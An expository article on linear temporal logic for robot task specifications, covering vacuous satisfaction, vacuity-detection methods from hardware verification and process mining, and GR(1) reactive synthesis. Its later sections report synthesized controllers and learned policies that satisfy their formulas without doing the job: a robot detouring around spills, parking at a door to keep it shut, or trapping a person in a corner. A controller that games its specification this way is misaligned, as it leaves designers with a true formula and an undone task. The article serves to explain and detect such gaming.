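# Vacuous satisfaction and finite-trace semantics in robot temporal-logic objectives

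## Robot tasks written as temporal-logic formulas

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time, with statements such as "the robot never hits anyone" or "the parcel eventually arrives". Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known member, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a tool for verifying computer programs. Roboticists now also use it to describe tasks. A designer writes a formula for what the robot should achieve and avoid, and software uses the formula to plan the robot's actions, train it or test it. The method works only as well as the formula matches the intended task, and a formula can be true of a run in which the robot did not do the job.

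### Propositions, labels and traces

The smallest unit of such a formula is an atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at each moment. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) use a floor plan with a kitchen, a lab, an office, a closet and a meeting room, and their propositions include "the robot is in the lab" and "the robot is within the wifi range". A labelling function L maps each state of the robot to the set of propositions that are true in that state. As the robot moves, these sets form a sequence called the trace. A drive that starts at the charger might give {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}. Propositions can also describe the surroundings. "There is a cup on the table" becomes false when a person takes the cup away, wherever the robot is.

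Designers can choose what counts as one step. They can record a new set of labels only when the labels change, each time the robot enters a new cell of a map, or at fixed time intervals. The choice affects the meaning of a formula. In the floor-plan example, one requirement is that the robot be in the meeting room at the next step after every visit to the kitchen. If a step is a change of labels, the robot can stay in the kitchen for any length of time before going to the meeting room, but if a step is a clock tick, it must be in the meeting room by the next tick.

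### The operators, over infinite and finite traces

LTL adds four temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). It was originally defined for infinite traces. LTLf has the same syntax but applies to finite traces, and the usual reference for its definition is De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The table shows when each formula is true at step i, where "last" is the final step of a finite trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

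| Formula | Infinite trace (LTL) | Finite trace (LTLf) |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at i+1 | i < last, and φ is true at i+1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at some j ≥ i | φ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ last |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at every j ≥ i | φ is true at every j with i ≤ j ≤ last |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ at every k with i ≤ k < j | the same, with j ≤ last |

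"Eventually" includes the present step, so F φ is true if φ is true now. The X in the right-hand column is the strong next, which is false at the last step because no next step exists. LTLf also has a weak next, written N here, and N φ is true at the last step whatever φ is. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the Lean proof assistant, states that N φ is equivalent to X φ ∨ ¬X true.

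Many roboticists choose finite-trace semantics for practical reasons. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024), whose example task is building an arch from blocks, adopts LTLf because robotic tasks must finish in finite time. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023) cites the robot's limited power supply. Both reasons fit tasks with a natural end, such as building an arch, better than ongoing tasks, such as keeping watch at night.

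### A delivery and a patrol

Consider a robot that carries a parcel across a building and has to clean up any spill it detects on the way:

F delivered ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean)

The parcel must arrive at some point, the robot must never collide with anything, and cleaning must follow whenever the robot detects a spill. In the last clause, "spill" is the antecedent (the trigger) and "F clean" is the consequent (the required response). Suppose a run has five steps, numbered 0 to 4, and produces the trace ∅, {spill}, ∅, {clean}, {delivered}, where ∅ means that no proposition is true. The first clause is true because "delivered" appears at step 4. The second is true because "collision" never appears. The third is true if the implication holds at every step. At step 1 the antecedent is true, so "clean" must appear at that step or later, and it appears at step 3. At the other four steps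 the antecedent is false, which makes the implication true without any cleaning. All three clauses are true, so the trace satisfies the formula.

The second task, patrolling two rooms forever, is written GF a ∧ GF b. Over an infinite trace, GF a means that at every step the robot is in room a or will be later, so it visits room a infinitely often. Tumova uses this formula in lecture slides for the instruction "Patrol offices A and B."

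The clauses of the two tasks differ in what a finite observation can establish. G ¬collision is a safety property, because any run that violates it does so within some finite beginning, and nothing later can repair the violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines a liveness property as one where every finite trace has some infinite continuation that satisfies the property. F delivered and G(spill → F clean) are both liveness properties, since a robot that has done neither task so far could still clean and deliver at the next step. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The delivery formula is already written in these two parts, while the patrol formula is purely a liveness property.

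Liveness formulas also differ in whether a finite execution can settle them. A single delivery makes F delivered permanently true, but no finite amount of patrolling determines whether GF a is true or false. This distinction disappears on finite traces, because every formula is either true or false once the trace ends. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore note that "liveness" is not a fully appropriate name for F φ in LTLf.

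### From formula to automaton

A formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a robot has to choose its actions one at a time. It therefore needs to keep track of which parts of the task remain, and it can do this with a finite automaton, which reads one label set per step and updates its state accordingly. Every LTLf formula has a corresponding deterministic finite automaton that ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

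Five states are enough for the delivery task. Four cover the combinations of whether the parcel has arrived and whether a spill is still waiting. The fifth is a failure state that the automaton enters on a collision and never leaves. Only "arrived, nothing waiting" is accepting. On the trace above, the automaton starts in "not arrived, nothing waiting", moves to "not arrived, spill waiting" at step 1, returns to its starting state at step 3, and reaches the accepting state at step 4.

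Infinite traces have no final state, so LTL formulas are translated into Büchi automata, which accept a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The five-state machine also works under this rule. For the patrol, the automaton waits for a, then for b, then marks a round complete and starts again. It accepts if it marks infinitely many rounds. A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, but Tumova and colleagues report that in practice it is usually much smaller than this worst case.

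A planner combines the automaton with a model of the robot to form a product. Each state of the product pairs a robot location with an automaton state, so a map of ten cells and the five-state delivery automaton give at most fifty pairs. Tumova and colleagues describe planning as a search for a lasso, a finite path that leads into a cycle through an accepting pair. For the patrol, the lasso is a drive to room a followed by an endless loop between a and b. If the product contains no lasso, no plan for that model satisfies the formula.

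Spills complicate this because the robot does not control when they occur. If the environment can act on its own, planning becomes a game in which the robot needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. If chance is involved, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action determines the probabilities of the possible next states. Both cases generally require a deterministic automaton. For some LTL formulas, this automaton needs a more complicated acceptance rule, and its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

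### How a formula enters a robot's design

The oldest of these uses in robotics is synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs the controller from the formula. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a method that takes a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task in a fragment of LTL, and generates a controller that is guaranteed to achieve the task, but only in the admissible environments. In the GR(1) fragment, the specification has the form "if the environment assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". According to *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018), formal synthesis yields either a controller that is correct by construction or a proof that the task cannot be done.

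Reinforcement learning works without the model. The robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The simplest way to bring in a formula is an acceptance reward, a fixed amount given at the end of an episode if and only if the trace satisfies the formula. A policy that maximises this reward also maximises its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) has a variant that gives a reward at each step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. The two rewards create different incentives. If a delivery robot finishes its task and then stands still for ten steps while its trace still satisfies the formula, it receives the per-step reward ten more times but the acceptance reward only once.

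An acceptance reward gives the learner no guidance until it first succeeds by chance. Shaped rewards provide intermediate signals. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, assigns each combination of time and product state a number Φ that reflects its distance from acceptance, and rewards the learner at every step with the change in Φ. Over an episode, these rewards sum to the final Φ minus the initial Φ. The final Φ has one value for all accepting ends and a lower value for all rejecting ends, so the shaping does not change the set of optimal policies. Shaped rewards that lack this structure may change which policies are optimal.

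Robustness, a real number that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula, can also provide a graded signal. It requires propositions built from measurable quantities, such as "the distance to the wall is at least half a metre". *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) does not use LTLf as its reward language, partly because LTLf lacks such quantitative semantics.

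A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a function that gives the next state for each label set, and a function that gives the reward. In its example, a robot in an office grid has to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the office without coffee also gives no reward, so the reward depends on history as well as location. The policy therefore takes both the robot's state and the machine's state as input. A machine with no terminal states describes a task that never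 ends. Reward machines can express any reward that depends on the history through finitely many regular expressions, which covers more than LTLf does. For example, "the trace has even length" is a regular condition that no LTLf formula expresses.

A formula can also be used outside the reward. A monitor runs the formula's automaton alongside the robot and reports violations, and a stricter version, a shield, blocks actions that would cause them. A formula has the least influence on the robot when it is used only for evaluation. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses LTLf properties to check whether a recorded manipulation was safe at every stage. Bacchiani criticizes the field for reporting the same two numbers, satisfaction probability and task return, for all these uses, although evaluating a policy with a formula is very different from training it with one.

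### Why designers prefer formulas to hand-set costs

The alternative is to assign a number to each good and bad event and have the robot maximise the total. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how this fails. A robot should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Route 1 always passes through a bad state once before reaching the goal. Route 2 reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it enters a bad state and stays there forever. Route 2 is better for every p below 1, because Route 1 never succeeds.

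Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, each step in a bad state incurs a penalty r, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step. Route 1 is worth 0.8 − r. On Route 2 the endless penalty sums to r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r, so the route is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. Route 2 is worth more when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, this holds for any penalty above 0.16. At p = 0.3, 1 − 5p is negative, so no positive penalty works. A more slippery floor can therefore make the task impossible to specify with these weights, although the formula ¬bad U goal describes it correctly for every p.

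Formulas are also convenient. Few people can choose a sensible numerical penalty for scuffing a wall, but many familiar learning tasks can be written as one-line formulas. For example, balancing a pole is G ¬dropped, and a taxi ride is F(pickup ∧ F dropoff).

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares which rankings of policies each formalism can produce, and finds that LTL and ordinary step-by-step rewards can each produce some that the other cannot. For example, LTL can rank policies that combine two options A and B above policies that repeat either one, which ordinary rewards cannot do. Littman and colleagues themselves do not recommend plain LTL for learning, because the best policy for a formula such as G good can depend on whether a probability is exactly 1 or only very close to it.

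### True formulas, undone tasks

Suppose the delivery robot learns a route around the corridor where spills happen. Its trace might be ∅, ∅, {delivered}. The clause G(spill → F clean) is true at every step because spill never is, and the robot gets the same acceptance reward as one that stopped to clean. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which part of a formula does not affect whether it is true. Whether it is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. The satisfaction probability is 1 in both cases, but the detour is sensible for a courier and defeats the purpose for a robot that was also supposed to keep the floor dry.

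The other difficulty comes from the difference between the two columns of the operator table. A designer may have infinite traces in mind while the robot trains and runs in episodes of, say, 200 steps. If a spill appears at step 199, the last step, the robot has no time to clean it and the delivery formula is false on the finite trace, although the robot might have satisfied it with another minute. The meaning of the patrol formula changes more, because on a finite trace GF a depends only on whether the robot is in room a at the last step.

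## When a formula holds vacuously, and how that is detected

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous satisfaction before roboticists did. They verify chip designs with model checkers, programs that determine whether every run of a system model satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If some run violates the formula, the model checker prints that run as a counterexample, which the engineer can use to look for the bug. If every run satisfies it, most tools report only success, so the engineer can't tell from the output whether the formula holds vacuously.

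### Antecedent failure

The standard example is G(request → F grant), "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A circuit that never receives a request satisfies this formula even if an engineer forgot to connect its grant wire. Beatty and Bryant (1994) named this problem antecedent failure in their work on verifying a microprocessor. Requests come from the circuit's environment, and Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that an environment that sends none makes the formula true of any circuit.

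The simplest remedy is to write a second formula by hand, stating that the trigger can occur, and check it too. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, describe this as the prevailing practice in industry at the time. They mention a commercial tool, FormalCheck, which searched for triggers that never become true. For the delivery robot, an engineer would check that at least one run of the model contains a spill. Such checks depend on the engineer thinking of every trigger, and they miss cases where the irrelevant part of the formula is not an antecedent.

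### Testing a formula by changing it

In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh of the IBM Haifa Research Laboratory defined vacuous satisfaction in terms of irrelevant subformulas. If a model M satisfies a formula φ, and still satisfies it whatever formula replaces the subformula ψ, then ψ does not affect φ in M. M satisfies φ vacuously if at least one subformula of φ does not affect φ in M.

A subformula has infinitely many possible replacements, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed that testing one is enough for each occurrence, and that the occurrence's polarity determines which one. An occurrence has positive polarity under an even number of negations and negative polarity under an odd number. Since a → b means ¬a ∨ b, an antecedent has negative polarity and a consequent has positive polarity. Making a positive occurrence true at fewer steps can make the whole formula harder to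 satisfy but never easier. The formula is therefore hardest to satisfy when a positive occurrence is replaced with "false" or a negative one with "true". A model that satisfies the formula after that replacement would satisfy it after any other.

To test for vacuity, the engineer first checks φ, then replaces one occurrence at a time with whatever strengthens φ the most, and checks each new formula. If any of these stronger formulas holds, φ passed vacuously. *LASA* (2025), which describes a tool that uses a language model to help generate security properties for chips, reuses this check and bounds its running time by the time for one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the formula.

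The table below applies the test to the delivery formula, F delivered ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean). The last two columns each treat a run from the previous section as if it were the only run of a model. In one, the robot cleans a spill, and in the other, it detours around the spills.

| Part replaced | Polarity | Replaced by | The clause becomes | Still true when the robot cleans? | Still true on the detour? |
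|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | positive | false | F false, which is never true | no | no |
| collision | negative | true | G ¬true, which is never true | no | no |
| spill | negative | true | GF clean | no | no |
| clean | positive | false | G ¬spill | no | yes |

In the bottom row, "false" replaces "clean". Because F false can never hold, G(spill → F false) is true only if no spill ever occurs, so it simplifies to G ¬spill. The detour satisfies this stronger clause, so cleaning played no part in its success. In the run where the robot cleans, the stronger clause fails, so the third clause was exercised, meaning that the truth of the whole formula depended on it.

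The "spill" row can reveal a different kind of vacuity, in which no antecedent fails. GF clean holds over an infinite trace if the robot cleans infinitely often, for example on an hourly schedule. Such a robot satisfies the third clause whether or not spills occur, so "spill" has no effect in the test even though the floor is clean.

The test cannot detect a lack of hazards in the "collision" row. Replacing "collision" with "true" gives G ¬true, which is false in every run, so the test never reports the clause as vacuous, even for a robot in an empty hall. To get evidence that the robot avoided something, a designer has to write the hazard into the formula, for instance as G(person_near → ¬collision). The same replacement then gives G ¬person_near, which holds if nobody ever came close.

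### Witnesses that a clause mattered

Beer and colleagues also introduced witness formulas. A formula φ′ is a witness formula for φ if a model satisfies φ non-vacuously exactly when it satisfies both φ and φ′. The witness formula for G(request → F grant) requires that some run contain a request, and the one for the cleaning clause would require that some run contain a spill. A model satisfies an LTL formula only if every run does, so checking that some run contains a spill requires either a branching-time logic, which can express this directly, or a check that the model fails to satisfy G ¬spill.

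The second option also produces an example. If the model checker refutes the version of the delivery formula that contains G ¬spill, it prints a run that violates that version. The run still satisfies the original formula, as every run of the model does, so it must contain a spill and a later cleaning. An engineer would want to see this before trusting the result. *LASA* calls such a run an "interesting witness" and states that a model checker can generate one in polynomial space.

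Engineers also need to know which part of a formula caused a vacuous pass, and the size of the part reported affects how easily they can diagnose the problem. In an Intel design described by Armoni and colleagues, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed one signal at false, and a formula about two consecutive events passed vacuously. The engineers could easily see what was wrong when the tool reported the larger subformula that had no effect, but the message was much harder to read when it reported a single signal inside that subformula. Armoni and colleagues therefore recommend checking the largest subformulas first and looking inside one only if it affects the result. This at most doubles the number of checks.

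### When a proposition appears more than once

Each proposition in the delivery formula appears once, so each has a single polarity. In many other formulas, a proposition appears with both polarities. For example, G(docked → X docked) states that once a robot docks, it stays docked. "Docked" is negative on the left of the arrow and positive on the right. Replacing both occurrences with "true" gives a formula that is true over every infinite trace, and so does replacing both with "false". A test that used only these constants would therefore always classify "docked" as irrelevant to the formula, even though it is the formula's only proposition.

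Replacing one occurrence at a time also has a weakness, because it can report that a proposition matters when it does not. In G(p → p), p is irrelevant because everything implies itself. But changing only the first p to "true" gives G p, and changing only the second to "false" gives G ¬p, both of which can fail.

Armoni and colleagues define trace vacuity by replacing a subformula with an arbitrary pattern of truth values, one for each step. The subformula does not affect φ if φ stays true on every run for every such pattern. In G(docked → X docked), the pattern "true now, false at the next step" makes the formula false, so docking matters. No pattern makes G(p → p) false, so p does not matter there. A model checker can test this by adding a free variable to the model, which can take either truth value at each step, and substituting it for the subformula.

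Another advantage of trace vacuity is that adding an unrelated proposition to the model does not change its verdict on an LTL formula. The 1997 definition lacks this stability because it allows only replacements that the logic can express. In a model with one run, where the robot sits on its dock forever and "docked" is the only proposition, every step looks the same, so any LTL formula is either true at all steps or false at all steps. Replacing "docked" in G(docked → X docked) with any such formula therefore gives a true result, and the 1997 definition counts the pass as vacuous. If the model also has a proposition for a ceiling lamp that switches on and off, replacing "docked" with "lamp" gives G(lamp → X lamp), which is false. The pass is then no longer vacuous under the 1997 definition, even though the robot behaves the same way. Gurfinkel and Chechik later showed that trace vacuity's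 stability does not carry over to branching-time logics, and they proposed a further definition that agrees with trace vacuity on LTL.

The test of single occurrences can find problems that trace vacuity misses. Consider charged ∧ G(spill → charged), which requires the battery to be charged at the start and whenever there is a spill. If no spill ever occurs, the second "charged" has no effect. The proposition as a whole still matters, because making it false at step 0 falsifies the formula. Only the test of single occurrences finds the problem, as it did for the wrong environment assumption in Intel's design. Armoni and colleagues conclude that a thorough tool should run both tests and let the user decide which alerts to ignore. They also prove that if a subformula has only one polarity, all these definitions agree and replacing it with a constant is sufficient.

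### Equivalent formulas with different verdicts

A vacuity test that works on the text of a formula can give different results for equivalent formulas. For example, F delivered is equivalent to delivered ∨ X F delivered, which means that the parcel is delivered now or will be at some later step. Suppose every run of a model starts with the parcel undelivered and ends with it delivered. The short version does not pass vacuously, because replacing "delivered" with "false" makes it false. In the long version, replacing only the first "delivered" with "false" leaves X F delivered, which is still true, so the test reports a vacuous pass.

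In *Semantic Vacuity*, Petric Maretic, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2015) argue that all earlier definitions give inconsistent and counter-intuitive results because they depend on a formula's wording. They propose a semantic definition for LTL, under which a model that satisfies one formula vacuously also satisfies every equivalent formula vacuously. The definition first separates a formula into parts in a way that does not depend on its wording. They also give an algorithm that works on Büchi automata and so covers some properties that LTL cannot express, and they report that the definition and its tests are practical on real-world examples.

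A designer debugging a formula by hand may still prefer the syntactic test because it shows which parts of the formula had no effect. The semantic test is safer when software generates or simplifies the formula before the check, since rewriting the formula cannot change the result.

### Models, single traces and activation counts

All these definitions apply to a model, which usually has many runs. A model satisfies G(spill → F clean) vacuously through antecedent failure only if none of its runs contains a spill. Suppose a robot's model has a thousand possible runs, and the robot encounters and cleans a spill in only one of them. The clause is not vacuous in the model, although it is vacuous on the other 999 traces. The model-level result shows that the clause can matter but does not measure how often it does.

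A robot can do its job and still produce a vacuous trace, so it is also a mistake to treat every such trace as a fault. On most days nobody spills anything, and a robot that delivers its parcel on such a day has done its job. Someone who evaluates a robot from recordings has only the traces, so a useful measure has to count how often the trigger, here a spill, occurred across them.

Researchers in process mining have developed such counts. They look for rules in event logs, such as the records of a hospital's treatment steps, and often write the rules in DECLARE, a language whose patterns correspond to LTLf formulas. Its "response" rule, "if a occurs, b must eventually follow", corresponds to G(a → F b). *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) defines an activation as an event that creates an obligation for other events in the same trace. The activation is a fulfilment if the trace meets the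 obligation and a violation if it does not. A trace with no activation satisfies the rule vacuously.

Suppose a robot's log has spills at steps 3, 20 and 41 and cleanings at steps 9 and 25. The rule has three activations, two fulfilments and one violation. The LTLf formula is false on this trace, while the counts show that the robot dealt with two of the three spills. On the detour, the formula is true but there are no activations, so the share of activations fulfilled is zero divided by zero. An evaluator therefore has to report that there is no evidence about cleaning, rather than a perfect score.

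The problem is especially serious in process mining because software searches a log for rules that are never violated, and it will find many about events that never happened. Cecconi, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2018), in *Interestingness of traces in declarative process mining*, warn that such rules can be uninteresting or even misleading. They observe that people read and write these rules as if-statements with a definite trigger, so their method, Janus, has the user state that trigger, the activation condition, explicitly. Each time the condition occurs, Janus checks what the rule requires of the trace before and after it, using a version of LTLf that can also refer to the past. This takes at most quadratic time in the length of the trace.

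An evaluator who reports activation counts has to say which condition counts as the trigger, because logically equivalent formulas can have different triggers. The cleaning clause is equivalent to its contrapositive, G(¬F clean → ¬spill), which means that whenever no cleaning is still to come, there is no spill. On the three-step detour, the original clause is never activated. The contrapositive is activated and fulfilled at all three steps, because at each step there is no spill and no cleaning still to come.

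Some researchers have tried to derive activation from the meaning of the rule instead. *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining* criticises earlier measures for covering only a fixed list of rule patterns, and defines activation and vacuous satisfaction for arbitrary temporal formulas over finite traces. Di Ciccio and colleagues (2018) implement this approach by adding information about relevance to the rule's finite automaton, and test it on real-life data. An automaton is a natural place for this information because its transitions can show when an obligation arises. In the delivery automaton, the robot acquires a new obligation when the state changes from "nothing waiting" to "spill waiting".

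Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) give a probabilistic interpretation to if-then rules and use it to adapt measures from association-rule mining, which finds patterns such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter". Two common measures are support, the share of all cases in which both the antecedent and the consequent hold, and confidence, the share of cases with the antecedent in which the consequent also holds. Confidence alone doesn't show how often the antecedent holds, since a rule whose antecedent held only once has a confidence of 1 if the consequent held too. Reporting both measures distinguishes a robot that cleaned one spill in a thousand episodes from one that cleaned five hundred. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) extends these measurements from single rules to sets of rules.

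### How common vacuity is in engineering

The best-known figure comes from Beer and colleagues at IBM Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal-verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that "vacuous passes always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure summarizes several years of their experience, and the accounts that cite it do not give the number of designs or specifications. It also covers only first runs, when a model is most likely to contain mistakes. It is good evidence that experienced engineers often get vacuous passes, but weaker evidence for any exact rate.

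Intel's experience suggests that vacuity often comes from oversimplifying the model. Large designs are hard to model check, so engineers remove parts of the model and add assumptions until the problem is small enough. Armoni and colleagues found vacuity checks effective mostly when this simplification had removed something important. They also published results for seven properties from processor designs. For the six with complete results, the tool tested 81 subformulas and occurrences, and 20 of them had no effect. Thirteen of those 20 belonged to a single property. The properties were meant to illustrate the tool's performance, so these numbers do not estimate how common vacuity is. Testing for vacuity took about as long as verification for one property (2,051 seconds versus 1,936) but about 26 times as long for another (16,132 seconds versus 611).

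In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (2011), Post, Hoenicke and Podelski describe work at Bosch on detecting vacuity before any system exists. They check whether a set of requirements forces one of its members to be vacuous in every system that satisfies them all. In their example, one requirement specifies what must happen if someone holds a button for more than 5 seconds, and another states that nobody ever holds the button for more than 3 seconds. The two do not contradict each other, but the second guarantees that the first never applies. The delivery robot's cleaning clause would become vacuous in the same way if another engineer added the requirement G ¬spill.

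One tool for detecting vacuity turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks and combines the automata. Each automaton tracks how far a run has progressed towards violating its requirement. If no run that respects the other requirements can reach the last stage before a violation, part of the requirement is redundant and the tool reports it as vacuous. The tool was applied to ten software components from automotive projects, including driver assistance and engine control. Each component had between 10 and 81 requirements, all of which engineers had already reviewed by hand.

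The tool showed that eight components had no vacuity, found one vacuous requirement in a ninth, and ran out of memory on the tenth. The vacuous requirement specified what the car should do when the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver brakes. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", and the formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. The two requirements were more than 60 requirements apart in the document, and the reviewers had missed the conflict. Finding and fixing it took about 30 minutes.

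Bosch found one vacuous requirement among the 248 in the nine decided components, far below IBM's 20%, but the two figures measure different things. IBM counted formulas that were vacuous in one model at an early stage, while Bosch counted requirements that would be vacuous in every possible system, after a review. Requirements that pass the Bosch test can therefore still be vacuous in a particular system. Neither figure covers robots choosing their own routes, so neither gives a rate for robot tasks.

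Engineers can also check for vacuity by mutating requirements, without building automata for each stage of a violation. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) first rewrites a requirement so that negations apply only to atomic propositions. It then replaces one proposition, together with any negation on it, with "false". If the full set of requirements implies this stronger version, any system that satisfies the set does so vacuously. Robot specifications that separate environment assumptions from guarantees have a related weakness, because a failed assumption can make the whole list of guarantees hold vacuously.

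### Vacuities that engineers ignore

*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) reports from earlier literature that engineers do not regard all the vacuities that tools detect as problems. Some definitions also require computationally demanding algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for results that are of no interest. This seems to conflict with IBM's claim that vacuous passes always indicated a real problem, though Ben-David was an author of both papers. The findings probably differ because the later tests cover more. Armoni and colleagues describe the 1997 detection method as quite limited, and their own tool, which checks every subformula and occurrence, sometimes found only a redundant part of the specification. Similarly, "spill" has no effect on whether the robot that cleans every hour satisfies the clause, but few designers would want to change the robot's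 behaviour.

Ben-David and colleagues therefore narrow the definition to temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions in temporal logic. Such a condition can take several steps to complete. In G((spill ∧ X spill) → F clean), for example, the robot has to clean only if a spill is still there one step after it appears. If every spill dries within a step, spills occur but the condition is never met. In their experience this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. They detect it from the automaton that the model checker already builds for the original formula, so the check adds very little running time. The check also produces an explanation of why the formula is vacuous.

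The word "always" again rests on the experience of the method's proposers with hardware, where a model without requests is usually a mistake. A robot can cause the antecedent failure itself by choosing where to go. An engineer can find the cause by checking for a run with a spill in two models, one in which the robot may take any available action and one in which it follows its chosen plan. If neither model contains such a run, the model of the building probably lacks spills. If only the first does, the plan keeps the robot away from them.

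## Robot controllers that succeed by making their assumptions false

A robot that stays away from spills avoids triggering one clause of its specification. If the specification requires the robot to meet its guarantees only when its assumptions about the environment hold, the robot can avoid every guarantee by making one assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this.

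### Synthesis as a game against the environment

Reactive synthesis looks for a controller that always wins a game against the environment. At each step, the environment sets the propositions that the robot doesn't control, such as whether a door is open. The robot sees these values and then sets its own, such as which cell to move to.

Most tasks are impossible if the environment can behave in any way at all. No robot can carry parcels through a door that never opens, so the designer assumes that the door opens from time to time and asks for a controller that satisfies "assumptions imply guarantees".

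Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas based their mission-planning method on specifications of this kind, and GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", has become a common form for them in robotics. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its central condition as

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p is a goal for the environment, each q is a goal for the robot, and both are Boolean combinations of atomic propositions. A full specification also has starting conditions and safety rules for both players. A safety rule can refer only to the present step and the next one. The robot wins an infinite run if it reaches each of its goals infinitely often, or if the environment reaches at least one of its own goals only finitely often. A player with no legal move loses immediately.

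The restricted form makes synthesis tractable. The computation required is quadratic in the number of states, which can itself grow exponentially with the number of propositions, whereas synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time.

GR(1) also uses a strict version of the implication, under which the robot must keep its safety rules until the environment breaks one of its own safety rules. A robot therefore can't hit someone now and be excused because the environment breaks a rule later. This requirement protects the robot's safety rules but not its goals.

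### A robot parked at a door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, explain the problem with a door that never opens while the robot stands just inside it. In a slightly extended version, a sensor stops the door from moving in either direction while the robot is there, and the robot has to deliver parcels to the next room again and again:

- Assumption 1: GF open
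- Assumption 2: G(at_door → (open ↔ X open))
- Guarantee: GF delivered

The robot starts next to the closed door. One winning controller does what the designer wants. The robot steps back so the door can move, then waits. Under assumption 1, the door eventually opens. The robot then steps forward, the sensor holds the door open, and the robot goes through and delivers its parcel.

Another winning controller never moves the robot. Since the robot is at the door in step 0, assumption 2 forces the environment to keep the door closed in step 1. The robot stays where it is, so the door must also be closed in step 2 and in every later step. Because the door never opens, assumption 1 is false, and the implication is true even though the robot delivers nothing and neither player breaks a safety rule.

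This is antecedent failure for the whole specification. If "false" replaces the guarantee, as in the mutation test for vacuity, the formula states only that the assumptions fail, and the parked robot satisfies this in every run. (On finite traces, a robot that decides when to stop could also falsify assumption 1 by ending the run while the door is closed.)

The designer can't fix this by deleting either assumption. Without the first, the door could stay shut no matter what the robot did, and without the second, it could close whenever the robot approached.

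### Why the algorithm chooses to block

Software can return a useless controller even when a useful one exists. Ehlers and colleagues trace this to how the standard GR(1) algorithm builds its strategy. The algorithm works backwards from each of the robot's goals, collecting positions from which the robot can get closer to that goal. Where the robot can't force progress, the algorithm looks for a waiting zone, a set of positions where the robot can stay as long as the environment does not reach one of its own goals. In each position, the finished controller makes the move that the algorithm found first, because moves found early normally belong to short routes.

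The algorithm that builds the controller can let the robot succeed by making its assumptions false in two ways. First, it counts any position where the environment has no legal move as a win for the robot, so it finds these positions in the first round, possibly before it finds moves that lead towards the goal. For example, if people are assumed to always step away from the robot, a robot that traps someone in a corner wins immediately. Second, it accepts a position where a door can't open as a valid place to wait for the door, just as it accepts one where the door can open.

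In Ehlers and colleagues' main example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which may be a person or another robot. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if it has been next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle is in the lower left corner, the synthesized robot often goes there and traps it instead of continuing the patrol. The robot heads for its goal only if the goal is already very close.

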